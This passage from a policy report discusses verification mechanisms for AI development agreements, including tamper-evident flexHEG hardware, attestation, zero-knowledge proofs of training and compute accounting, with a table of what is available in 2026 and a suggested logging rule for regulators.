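Ansari replies that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, which is how international nuclear inspections work. This argument is convincing for a domestic regulator that can enter the building and revoke an operator's license, but weaker between rival governments, which may not trust the chip's manufacturer either. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion study of controls on models in use, found none of those controls adequate against a highly capable state that was running the model itself.

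Petrie and his colleagues would publish the flexHEG designs so that anyone could examine them, and take sample devices apart to check that the devices match the designs. They expect that reaching a very high standard of physical security could take several years.

### What is available in 2026

The table separates what an operator could buy or do today from what researchers have shown on a small scale and what exists only as a design.

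| Method | Available now | Prototype or pilot | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Hashing logs and opening selected entries | Rerunning parts of a training run | Firmware that commits to snapshots during frontier training |
| Attestation | Confidential computing on H100s | Confidential safety tests of models | A signed FLOP total for a frontier run |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nothing suitable for frontier training | Fine-tuning steps at up to 13 billion parameters; full training steps at about 10 million | A proof of a whole frontier run |
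| Compute accounting | Comparing declared jobs with billed chip-hours | Classifying jobs from telemetry | Signed receipts from flexHEG hardware |

In an April 2026 taxonomy, Ansari rates billing records as deployable now. Ansari lists proofs of training, metering built into chips, flexHEG and attestation good enough for regulators as still needing research and development, a category defined as plausible ideas without working prototypes. That definition is slightly too harsh on zero-knowledge proofs, since prototypes exist for fine-tuning. Ansari cites an estimate that metering built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years before enough chips have it.

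*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated compute accounting more favorably in 2025, giving it medium feasibility and less than a year to prepare. The two assessments are compatible because the version it rated relies on classifying jobs and rerunning samples of them rather than on new chips.

A regulator writing a rule today could require operators to file a hash of their logs every day and to open randomly chosen entries on request during the 60 days suggested earlier for keeping logs. Once an independent laboratory had tested the hardware, the rule could let operators file signed totals instead and delete the detailed telemetry sooner.
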